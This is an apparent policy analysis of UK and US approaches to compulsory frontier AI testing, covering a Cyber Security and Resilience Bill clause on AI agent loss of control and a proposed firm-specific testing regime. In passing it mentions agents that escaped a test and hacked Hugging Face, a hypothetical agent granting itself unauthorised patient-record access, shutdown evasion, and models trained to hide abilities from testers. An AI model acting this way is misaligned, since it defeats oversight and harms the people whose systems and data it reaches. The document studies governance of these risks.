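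Officials defend the practice as a proportionate use of existing powers. Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not mean more national security. He also said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. This threat is effective, like the one behind the British app store commitments, but it makes compliance hard to describe as voluntary.

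Critics from across American politics have described the framework as licensing in practice. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a licensing regime behind closed doors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. They are right about the practical effect on these two companies, since neither could sell its best model widely until officials were satisfied. It is less clear that every developer faces the same constraint, particularly a developer in China that publishes open weights and does not need the US government's goodwill.

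Many of the critics do want the government to have some power over releases. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order contained the beginnings of a workable system and should have made it mandatory. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and clear statutory process grounded in technical facts, and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include protections for free speech, because American courts might treat weights as speech.

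Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to private letters to individual companies, arguing that rules should be transparent and apply equally to everyone. The DMCC Act meets his demand for transparency, but his call for equal rules is a challenge to the British model too. The Act applies the same procedure and legal tests to every company but deliberately allows their duties to differ.

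The Anthropic case also shows why those legal tests matter. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the request to OpenAI as a sign that the policy was general. That weakens the suspicion of targeting but does not remove it, because OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after launching.

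In September, Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have meant only that the company was co-operating. But without a published standard, nobody could check whether its models had returned because they were safer or because its relations with the White House had improved.

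## The AI agent clause in the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In October 2026, the British government tabled a clause on AI agents for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would give ministers a broad power to set AI duties by regulations, rather than writing the duties into the statute or letting a regulator write them for each firm. Ministers can make regulations faster than Parliament can pass an Act. But companies cannot read their duties in the statute, and Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

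The House of Lords agreed to the clause at report stage on 26 October. The Bill had started in the Commons, so MPs also had to accept the clause before it could become law. It is not clear whether the Bill had completed its remaining stages by early December. Even if it had, AI developers would not have new duties straight away, because ministers plan to set the details later in regulations.

### A cyber security law for essential services

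The Bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require operators of essential services, such as electricity and health care, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Ministers want to extend the NIS Regulations to large data centres, companies that control the flow of electricity to smart appliances, and larger firms that manage other organisations' IT, according to Westminster Brief's record of the Lords second reading debate. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that companies providing these services in the UK are covered wherever they are established.

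AI developers were not on the list. Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told MPs in January that the Bill's scope was tight and limited to essential services (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, 2026).

### How ministers changed their position

In February, a peer asked whether cyber security law could deal with threats from AI. Lloyd (2026) answered for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that a range of existing rules applied to AI. Few of those rules would help much if an AI agent broke into a power company's network.

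That month, a Commons committee considered two modest amendments on AI incidents, which TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* reproduces. The amendments would have required a company reporting a cyber incident to describe the part played by any autonomous system based on machine learning. The body receiving the report would then have had 72 hours to share the technical details with AISI.

Peers wanted to go much further. Their proposals in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled by 26 August, would have:

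- added AI products to the digital services that the NIS Regulations cover, alongside search engines
- kept those products off the British market until AISI had approved them as incapable of crossing "red lines", such as evading shutdown or helping hostile groups to develop biological weapons
- let ministers acquire a power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency
- given AISI the power to set standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them, and make a company suspend one that failed

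The red lines would have been very difficult to enforce because testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can rarely prove that it lacks one. AISI would also have had to assess every AI product that counted as a regulated service, including many that posed little risk.

The last proposal, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, was the closest to a workable testing law. It combined access, a standard and a power to stop deployment, and AISI could have used it only where a system posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services. But it left the definition of a frontier system and the appeals procedure to ministers' regulations, so critics of the government's clause cannot assume that its opponents in the Lords would have put all the details in the statute.

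Ministers rejected the amendments covering AI vendors around the start of September, when the Lords committee was examining the Bill. On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were already exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) described the peers' campaign for emergency shutdown powers in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

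The government's public position changed on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the Bill could protect essential services against "AI cyber and loss of control risks" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations, and investigating incidents so that others could learn from them. The government tabled its clause a week later.

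The hack of Hugging Face and the summer's other agent incidents probably explain much of this change. But the hack took place in July, before ministers rejected the peers' amendments, so pressure from the Lords may have mattered too.

### What the clause does

The clause concerns loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Ministers will define the main terms in regulations, which can also provide for inspections, tests and penalties. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Consultation with industry is due to follow.

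Which incidents count as loss of control will depend on how ministers define the term. For example, a hospital might ask an AI agent to clear a backlog of appointments, and the agent might give itself access to patient records that nobody authorised it to see. This would count if the definition includes agents that go beyond their instructions, but it may not if the definition covers only agents that resist human instructions, because nobody told the agent to stop. Narayan's statement is not law, but it suggests the wider definition because it referred to agents acting "beyond their instructions".

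The advantage of leaving definitions to regulations is that British ministers could amend them without a new Act, whereas only California's legislature can close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed in SB 53. But ministers could narrow the definitions just as easily if a developer threatened to withhold its models from the UK.

The clause's focus on loss of control is a more serious limit on its use for frontier testing. A criminal who gets an obedient model to attack a hospital has not lost control of it, and neither has someone who uses one to plan a biological weapon. AISI tests for both kinds of misuse, but a power confined to loss of control would probably not let ministers require those tests. It could support tests of whether an agent escapes from a restricted environment or hides what it is doing. Those tests matter, but they cover only part of what testers need to know before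 a release.

### The argument over reach

The clause the Lords agreed to might cover AI developers outside the UK, such as those in San Francisco. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an UnHerd article published two days before the debate, Smith (2026) read it as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and make developers test their models. If an energy company or data centre used a model, or something built on an open-weight model, the model's developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier.

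The government describes the power as narrow and has published a factsheet on what it calls its agentic AI resilience measures. The Register, a technology news site, reported that model makers are not automatically covered.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Smith was describing what future ministers might do with the power, whereas "automatically" refers to what happens before anyone uses it. A company planning several years ahead has good reason to consider how ministers might use the power. But Smith's route into the Bill, through critical supplier status, is narrower than the article suggests, particularly for open-weight models.

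Smith also warned that regulation could delay British access to the best models. The article cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. This is some evidence that developers respond to regulation, but the UK had no law on frontier AI, so other causes must account for part of the delay. We cannot estimate from these figures how much delay an occasional test of an AI agent would add.

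Smith's complaint about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the Bill in November 2025 and tabled the AI clause more than eleven months later, one week before the Lords debated it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the Bill in June. Two Lords committees, on the constitution and on powers delegated to ministers, had reported in July, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Their reports came too early to consider the clause. By comparison, the CMA gave the public four weeks to comment on rules for a single company's search engine.

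### Designating a critical supplier

Clause 12 of the Bill lets the regulator of an essential service designate an individual company as a critical supplier. The regulator considers whether an incident affecting the supplier's systems could disrupt the essential service, and whether that disruption would significantly affect the economy or daily life. Unlike the CMA, the regulator does not need to show that the company has market power or a large turnover.

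Small companies can therefore qualify. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Narayan telling a Commons committee that size was a useful but imperfect proxy for risk, and that the critical supplier provisions could cover smaller firms. This suits AI, where a new developer with few sales might supply an agent that several hospitals rely on.

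However, the supplier seems to need a direct connection with the essential service. Two peers proposed amendment 15A to include companies that supply an operator through intermediaries. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, they said this would let regulators deal with dependencies "beyond immediate contractual suppliers". The peers would have had little reason to propose the amendment if regulators could already do that.

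If an electricity company uses an AI agent to help balance supply and demand, its regulator's power to designate the model's developer would depend on how the company obtained the model.

| How the model reaches the electricity company | Could the regulator designate the developer? |
|---|---|
| The company buys access from the developer | Yes, if a failure at the developer could cause serious enough disruption |
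| The company buys a cloud provider's service that includes the model | Probably not, because the cloud provider is the direct supplier |
| The company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers | Probably not, because the company no longer depends on the developer's systems |
| The company does not use the model, but attackers use it against the company | No, because the developer supplies nothing to the company |

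A developer could therefore become a critical supplier, but the regulator would mostly be concerned with what happens if the model stops working or someone tampers with it. That is a poor fit for frontier testing, because a model that is exceptionally good at hacking may be most dangerous when it works perfectly, and its developer might have no customers among essential services. The agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, so they could do harm without any essential service depending on them.

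A test based on harm is still a better starting point than one based on market power. A regulator applying clause 12 can concentrate on what an electricity company relies on now, without the five-year forecast that the CMA has to make.

The difference would have been smaller if Lord Ravensdale's amendment on systemic risk had passed. It would have stopped a regulator from designating a company solely because it supplied one operator. The regulator would have had to consider how many operators relied on the supplier and how easily they could replace it, which is similar to what the CMA asks about market power. Those questions make sense for a widely used cloud company, but they could exclude an AI developer whose agent controls a single, very important system.

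Designation would also achieve little without duties attached. The campaign group PauseAI UK complained, in written evidence published by UK Parliament, that critical suppliers faced designation without baseline duties. The CMA can write rules for each firm it designates, but ministers are expected to set the suppliers' duties through regulations, so suppliers would be designated individually but might all have the same duties.

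### National security directions

Clause 43 is a more forceful tool that lets ministers direct an individual company to act, or not to act, to address a national security risk. It is the closest British equivalent to the letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. As first drafted, the clause covered only companies the Bill already regulated.

In August, the government proposed to extend it to other companies that carry on essential activities or provide "essential goods or services", meaning goods or services whose loss would put an essential activity at risk of disruption. An AI developer could qualify if, say, hospitals could not run safely without its model. Ministers would first have to name the company, or describe a category that includes it, in regulations approved by both Houses. In an urgent case, they could make the regulations at once, but these would lapse after 28 days,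 not counting parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them.

The government also proposed a new kind of direction about vendors. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that these directions could include a ban on buying from risky vendors. A vendor direction would bind the customer and not the supplier. If ministers thought an AI model endangered the electricity network, they could order the electricity company to stop using it, remove it or modify it. They could do this wherever the developer was based, because they would not need to enforce anything against the developer.

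This avoids much of the difficulty of regulating companies in California or China. It is also more selective than the American order against Anthropic. But a vendor direction would not give AISI access to the model. Ministers would have to judge whether the model was risky from the evidence they already had, which might be very little if the developer had refused to co-operate with testers.

The proposed safeguards are better than those in the American case. Ministers could issue a direction only if they considered it necessary and proportionate. They would have to consult both the customer and the vendor where practicable, give reasons, and allow a reasonable time for any required action. They would also have to publish a notice of each vendor direction and report the number to Parliament every year. However, they could skip the consultation, withhold the reasons and leave details out of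 the notice on national security grounds. They could also forbid the customer and the vendor from revealing that the direction existed.

MPs had already raised the problem of secrecy about clause 43. On 10 February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether "some mechanism of Parliament" could scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister answered yes. Spencer returned to the exchange in a point of order on 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A security committee that meets in private could examine a secret direction, but a developer's competitors could not learn from the direction what ministers considered unsafe. Secret directions for routine testing would therefore lack one of the main benefits of the CMA's published notices.

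## A firm-specific testing requirement for AI developers, worked through

The CMA could not use the DMCC Act as it stands to order the kind of test that AISI runs. It would also struggle to prove that OpenAI or Anthropic has lasting market power, though both companies are now large enough for the Act, or nearly so. Otherwise, using the existing Act would be the simplest way to impose a testing requirement on them, because the CMA already has staff and powers.

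### Are the developers large enough?

A firm meets the turnover condition if its annual turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide (about $33.8 billion at $1.35 to the pound) or £1 billion in the UK.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) and $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), for a total of $33.3 billion in nine months. Even if revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, the same as in the quarter before it, the total for the year to September 2026 was $34.7 billion, or £25.7 billion. Anthropic therefore probably meets the condition, though a weaker dollar could change that.

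OpenAI probably did not meet the £25 billion worldwide threshold in September. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If no earlier quarter was higher, revenue for the year to September was at most about $30 billion, or £22 billion. But by the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that rate, it should pass the threshold by early 2027.

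Either company might already qualify on its UK turnover, but neither appears to have published a figure. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share still holds, Britain would have to supply about 12% of Anthropic's foreign revenue for the company's UK turnover to reach £1 billion. The CMA might find UK turnover hard to calculate, because about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. Section 8 of the DMCC Act counts turnover relating to UK users or customers, and Anthropic may not know how much of its revenue through Amazon comes from British customers.

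### Market power that changes hands within a year

The CMA would find it much harder to show market power. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. A year later Anthropic's was 70% higher than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's had almost tripled, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Google, by contrast, had led search by a wide margin for fifteen years when the CMA designated it.

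The two companies are also competing on price. OpenAI has made what The Straits Times called aggressive price cuts. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company with substantial market power can usually avoid such price cuts.

The CMA might have a better case if it chose a narrower activity, such as providing consumer assistants. Many people use ChatGPT out of habit, so OpenAI's position in that activity could last longer than its lead in selling models to businesses. But OpenAI's designation would then depend on its popularity with consumers, and the most dangerous model might belong to a company that sells nothing to them.

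### What the CMA could require today

Suppose the CMA designated OpenAI for its consumer assistant. It could then use the trust and transparency objective to make OpenAI tell users how often the assistant gets medical questions wrong, or which safety tests it ran on the current model. It could also make OpenAI warn business customers before replacing a model they rely on.

These duties could indirectly lead to some testing, because a company cannot give accurate figures for something it has never measured. The CMA would have a weak case for extending them to dangerous capabilities, since most people can choose between assistants without knowing whether one could help make a virus.

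The fair dealing and open choices objectives would help even less. Some of the permitted types of requirement could work against safety, because the CMA can forbid a firm from restricting how people use its service. If OpenAI blocked accounts that asked for help with hacking, a requirement of this type could make it justify the block. OpenAI would probably succeed, but a safety regulator would want the rule to encourage such blocks.

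The Act might not apply at all to a model that a company keeps for itself. Training a model for sale counts as a digital activity, but using one privately to trade shares or design chips may not. Such a model also has no outside users for the three objectives to protect.

### Which companies to designate

A new Act would first have to settle whether to regulate models or the companies that make them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies, and compared medicines with banking. American regulators approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks largely as companies because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

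AI developers have more in common with banks than with drug companies. A disloyal employee could sabotage a developer's safety systems, or a foreign government could steal a training method, and a rule about one model would not prevent either. Metreweli's comparison of AI testing with drug approval is therefore only partly right. A developer can also keep changing its product after the test.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, every developer above a threshold could have the same duties; they were not proposing a different rule for each company. The most useful part of their approach for a firm-specific law is the threshold, which in their example is $1 billion a year spent on developing advanced general-purpose AI. A company's spending changes less abruptly than its technology, and its accountants already record most of it.

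Training compute is less reliable. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds. Newer work supports their doubts. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a compute threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
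- reusing parts of other models
- expanding an existing model
- giving the finished model more computing power when it answers

It concludes that compute is still useful for picking out models that may need attention, but cannot be the whole basis of regulation.

A spending threshold can cover the wrong firms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company-wide thresholds may catch large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. They can also miss a small developer that builds a strong model cheaply.

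Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that designating any company whose model shows a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for one. Designating companies by general ability avoids most of this problem because companies like to advertise high scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks.

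An Act could combine these ideas. The regulator could designate a company if:

- its group spent more than £750 million on developing general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to this year, or it has a model no more than a year behind the frontier
- there are reasonable grounds to think that its development, use or release of models could cause severe harm in the UK

A company that hides its best model would still meet the first condition through its spending, and one that spends little would meet it through its benchmark scores. A bank that paid £20 million for a better fraud detector would meet neither part. The second condition resembles the harm-based test for critical suppliers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, except that it would also cover companies that don't supply an essential service.

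A developer might try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries, so the Act should count the whole group's spending, as the DMCC Act does for turnover. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

### The objective and the permitted duties

The Act would need an objective that protects more than the developer's customers. The objective could be to protect people in the UK, whether or not they use a company's models, from severe harm arising from the development, internal use or release of those models.

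As in section 20 of the DMCC Act, a closed list could limit what the regulator may impose. Four types of duty could oblige a company to:

- give AISI access to a model, with help from staff who know it well
- test a model for a stated danger and report the results
- notify the regulator of a substantial gain in capability or a serious incident
- keep a model contained during training and testing

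Three more could stop it from:

- releasing a model, or putting it to wider internal use, before the required tests are complete
- doing so when the results reach a stated level of danger and agreed safeguards are not in place
- training a model to hide its abilities in an official test, or penalising staff who speak to the testers

Ministers should set the levels of danger in regulations that Parliament approves, because how much risk the public must accept is a political choice. The regulator could then decide which tests show that a particular company's model has reached one of those levels.

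In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed starting mainly with principles and moving towards detailed rules as regulators learned more. They thought testing duties should stay general at first, partly because the best methods for drawing out a model's abilities can differ greatly between models, and the developer usually knows these methods best. Duties to report information could be quite specific from the start.

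They were writing about rules for all developers, but their reason for caution partly supports firm-specific rules. If the best method differs between models, a regulator can use a notice to require one company to follow a method that would not make sense for every company. The regulator would still need the company's help to find that method, so the notice should also require the company to share the techniques it uses itself.

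Their approach also relied on regulators overseeing the safety policies that companies write. But the American advocacy group ARI argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The binding notice should therefore set access, deadlines and conditions for release, even if the choice of test remains flexible.

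### Notices for three developers

Suppose the regulator has designated three developers. Alder spends £3 billion a year and sells AI agents, which run on its own servers, to customers including British hospitals. Birch spends £300 million and publishes the weights of models that are about eight months behind the frontier. Cedar spends £2 billion, sells fairly ordinary models, and keeps its strongest model in-house to write code and help design the next one.

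Alder's notice could follow the five headings of section 21:

1. **Requirement and activity.** Alder develops and supplies AI agents. Before any change likely to make them substantially more capable, it must give AISI the complete agent for ten working days, with its tools and usual running time, in versions with and without safeguards. It must not introduce the change until the tests are finished.
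2. **Reasons.** The notice serves the safety objective, and its permitted types are access and delay. The expected benefit is that the government will know whether the agent can attack a computer network unaided before hospitals depend on it.
3. **Start date.** The duty begins 14 days after the notice, because Alder already gives AISI access voluntarily.
4. **End date.** The duty ends with Alder's designation, after five years.
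5. **Other requirements.** If Alder has already reported a result under its duty to report incidents, it does not have to report it again.

Interpretative notes would explain what "substantially" means. They might say that it normally covers access to a new kind of tool, or a tenfold increase in how long an agent can work, but not a price cut or a bug fix. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted that a duty applying to each "new model" leads to arguments about what is new, because developers often adjust, combine and add to existing models. The "substantially" wording avoids this difficulty.

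Birch's notice would focus on the weeks before publication. Birch would have to give AISI the final weights 45 days before publishing them, and AISI would try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model, as users could do after release. Birch could not publish until the regulator had seen the results and had five working days to respond. If the model reached a stated level of danger, Birch might have to remove some of the model's knowledge of biology or offer the model only as an online service.

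Cedar may never release a model, so a duty to give notice before release might never apply to it. It would instead report every three months on the abilities of all its models, including those still in training, and tell the regulator within five days of discovering a large gain in ability. It would need AISI's test results before letting a model change its own training code or the software that monitors it. AISI would test the model on Cedar's machines so that the weights never left the company.

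Cedar is plausible. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it broadly, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company said its researchers had used the model to find severe flaws in every major operating system and browser.

### The same developers under one duty

Now suppose Parliament had passed a uniform duty requiring every developer that spends more than £750 million a year on general-purpose AI to give AISI each new model 30 days before releasing it to the public.

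| Developer | Under the uniform duty | Under its own notice |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | AISI tests every new model, including minor ones, but not an old model with powerful new tools | AISI tests any substantial upgrade, but could miss one that Alder wrongly treats as minor |
| Birch | AISI tests nothing, because Birch spends too little | AISI tests the weights before publication, but users could still make the model more capable afterwards |
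| Cedar | AISI tests only the weaker models that Cedar sells | AISI tests the strongest model before its internal role grows, unless Cedar conceals it |

The comparison makes the notices look better than they are, because this uniform duty is crude. Parliament could lower the spending threshold, include internal use and cover upgrades as well as new models. If it also applied Birch's 45 days to everyone, the duty would apply to all three developers, but Alder would have to hold back each upgrade for a month longer than its own notice requires, even though it can withdraw an agent that proves dangerous.

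A better uniform law could set requirements by category, with ten working days for closed agents, 45 days for open weights, and quarterly reports on internal models. This would achieve most of what the three notices do, and companies could read it in advance. The notices would work better mainly when the regulator learned something specific to one developer. If AISI found that Alder's agents behaved well in tests but badly during very long tasks, the regulator could lengthen Alder's test without delaying its competitors. Under the categories, it would have to change the rule for every company selling closed agents or do nothing.

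Neither law would do much about a developer in China that published its weights and did no business in Britain. The regulator could designate the company and send it a notice, but would have little way to enforce it.

### Testing time and release dates

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. On average, each company released one about every 31 days. Many were probably smaller versions, so the gap between major models is longer, though even that gap was sometimes short in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 went on general release 30 days after Fable 5.

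The table compares this average with the CMA's work on the publisher requirement for Google, and suggests shorter times for an AI regulator.

| Step | Time in Google's case | Releases by an average developer in that time | Possible time for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | 269 days | 9 | 90 days |
| Draft to decision | 126 days | 4 | 45 days |
| Time for the company to prepare | 183 days | 6 | 14 days |

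The CMA spent much of its designation investigation examining rival services and the future of the search market. An AI regulator would mostly have to check accounts and benchmark scores, so 90 days seems achievable. Fourteen days to prepare would be enough for Alder but not for a company that had never worked with AISI.

Even with these shorter times, a company could release about five models between the start of the investigation and the first duty, so the process is too slow for a sudden danger. But after designation, the notice would apply to each later model without a new decision. The relevant times would then be the 14 days AISI has to test Alder's agent and the 45 days it has to test Birch's weights.

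Consulting on and deciding a change to a notice would still take 45 days. For urgent cases, the regulator would need the power to impose a temporary rule within a day or two. It would have to publish its reasons, and the rule could last perhaps 28 days at most. The American order against Anthropic showed why that speed is useful, but also how easily officials can misjudge a rule they have not discussed with the company.

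Designation could also come too late for a company that grows unusually fast, such as Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year. The Act could let the regulator designate a company provisionally as soon as it met the spending or benchmark condition, and impose only access and reporting duties while investigating the risk.

### Bargaining with one company at a time

A regulator that negotiates with Alder for weeks may come to see the problem as Alder does. Its officials will rely on Alder's engineers for explanations, and some may hope to work for Alder. The regulator would also have fewer outsiders to correct Alder's account than the CMA has with Google.

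Some American officials are considering a different design, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Lawfare treats capture by industry as a hazard of any regulatory scheme, and sees the remedy in how the organisation is governed and how a public agency supervises it. Such an organisation would at least involve rival developers, whereas Alder would negotiate firm-specific rules alone.

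The regulator could restore some of that rivalry by publishing every draft except the details of dangerous tests, which it could show in confidence to independent experts and engineers from other developers. Competitors would have a reason to expose a weak test, although they might also recommend an unnecessarily slow one for Alder. AISI's advice should be public where possible, so that outsiders can see when the regulator has ignored it.

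Capture would also do less damage if it affected one notice rather than the whole rulebook. But other companies would soon ask for the same concession, and a regulator that had given Alder ten days would find it awkward to insist on twenty days for a similar company.

The complaint about unequal treatment matters because an extra ten days of delay for one company could be worth a great deal to its competitors. Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so this could be true even if a delay cost a company of that size only a small part of its sales. The regulator should therefore have to treat similar risks alike and explain any difference in its published reasons. A company should be able to challenge its own notice or a rival's.

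Birch would probably still object to waiting longer than Alder, because Birch's models are less capable. The regulator's best answer is that Birch cannot withdraw a model once it is released. That justifies a longer test but not an indefinite one, and if several of Birch's models passed easily, the regulator ought to shorten the period.

### Relying on the developer's information

A company could understate what its models can do, or fail to disclose a model. AI regulation already has this weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the UK, the EU and the United States all relied on the compute figures that developers reported, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the public to keep depending on developers for information about risk even under strong regulation.

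Firm-specific rules would increase this dependence in one respect, because the regulator would need to understand each company well enough to write its notice. But they would also give the regulator more precise ways to check what companies report. Cedar's notice could require a full list of models above a certain size and the computing time used by each. An auditor could compare the list with Cedar's electricity bills and payments for data centres. A large gap might mean that Cedar had left out a model.

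For Alder and Birch, AISI could run the tests itself instead of accepting their scores. It would still need the companies' help to get the best performance out of a model, and a developer could withhold its most effective technique. The regulator could ask for the company's own highest score on the same tasks and investigate if AISI's was much lower. A senior manager should have to certify the figures, with penalties for false ones. None of this would guarantee that the regulator found a hidden model, so staff who reported one would need strong legal protection.

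### AISI as tester and enforcer

The 375 releases in GovAI's study average almost one every eight days across the four companies. If AISI had to test each release for 30 days, it would be running nearly four tests at any time, before counting any other developer. If it had to test only releases with a substantial gain, as under Alder's notice, and one in four qualified, it would be running about one. Choosing which models to test therefore matters as much as AISI's budget, although a levy on designated companies could pay for more staff.

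The harder problem is that developers may be less open with AISI if it can fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow.

It would be better to leave AISI as the tester and give another body the power to designate companies, write notices and impose penalties. The Act could also stop that body from using what a company tells AISI voluntarily as evidence for a fine, unless the company had lied or there was an immediate danger. This would not entirely preserve AISI's present relationship with developers, because its results could still delay a release. Some of developers' current openness may also depend on their hopes of avoiding regulation, and could disappear whichever body enforced the rules.

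One drawback of the separation is that enforcement staff would understand the models less well than AISI does, and might hesitate to act on a result they could not themselves defend. AISI should therefore have to publish a short conclusion after each compulsory test, with any dangerous details removed, and the regulator should have to explain in public why it did or did not act.

### Losing access to foreign models

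Ministers' main worry is that developers would launch late in Britain or not at all. The best evidence comes from GovAI's study, the source of Smith's figures of 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU. The researchers found 68 late or missing releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

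Smith was therefore right that regulation was already delaying access, but the main regulatory cause was data protection law, particularly its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a release. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

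The delays rarely affected the most capable models. Britain never waited for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place, although European software developers could use it from the start. Meta had the highest share of late or missing releases, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

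The rate has also generally fallen over time. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that its developer had delayed or withheld in either place. Some models went only to selected organisations, and the researchers suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Even so, John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of such delays.

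The evidence suggests that companies respond to British rules but seldom give up the market over them. There is no evidence of how they would respond to a compulsory test before release, because the UK has never had one. A test that ran alongside the developer's own final checks might add no delay, as may have happened when AISI helped test Fable 5. A 45-day test of a model that was otherwise ready would add a 45-day delay, and the developer might launch elsewhere first.

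Even a short wait could harm cyber security. Smith's example was a flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If attackers abroad had a new model while British defenders were waiting for AISI, the test would make Britain less safe. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting hospitals, banks and security companies use the model during the test, with extra monitoring. That would work for Alder's agents but not for Birch's weights, which users in other countries could post online on the day of release.

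Firm-specific rules would help the regulator limit delays, because it could shorten one company's test without weakening the tests for other companies. They would also make threats to leave more effective. A developer could ask for a lighter test for itself, whereas under a uniform law it would have to persuade Parliament to change the law for everyone. The regulator would be under most pressure to agree when the developer had the best model.
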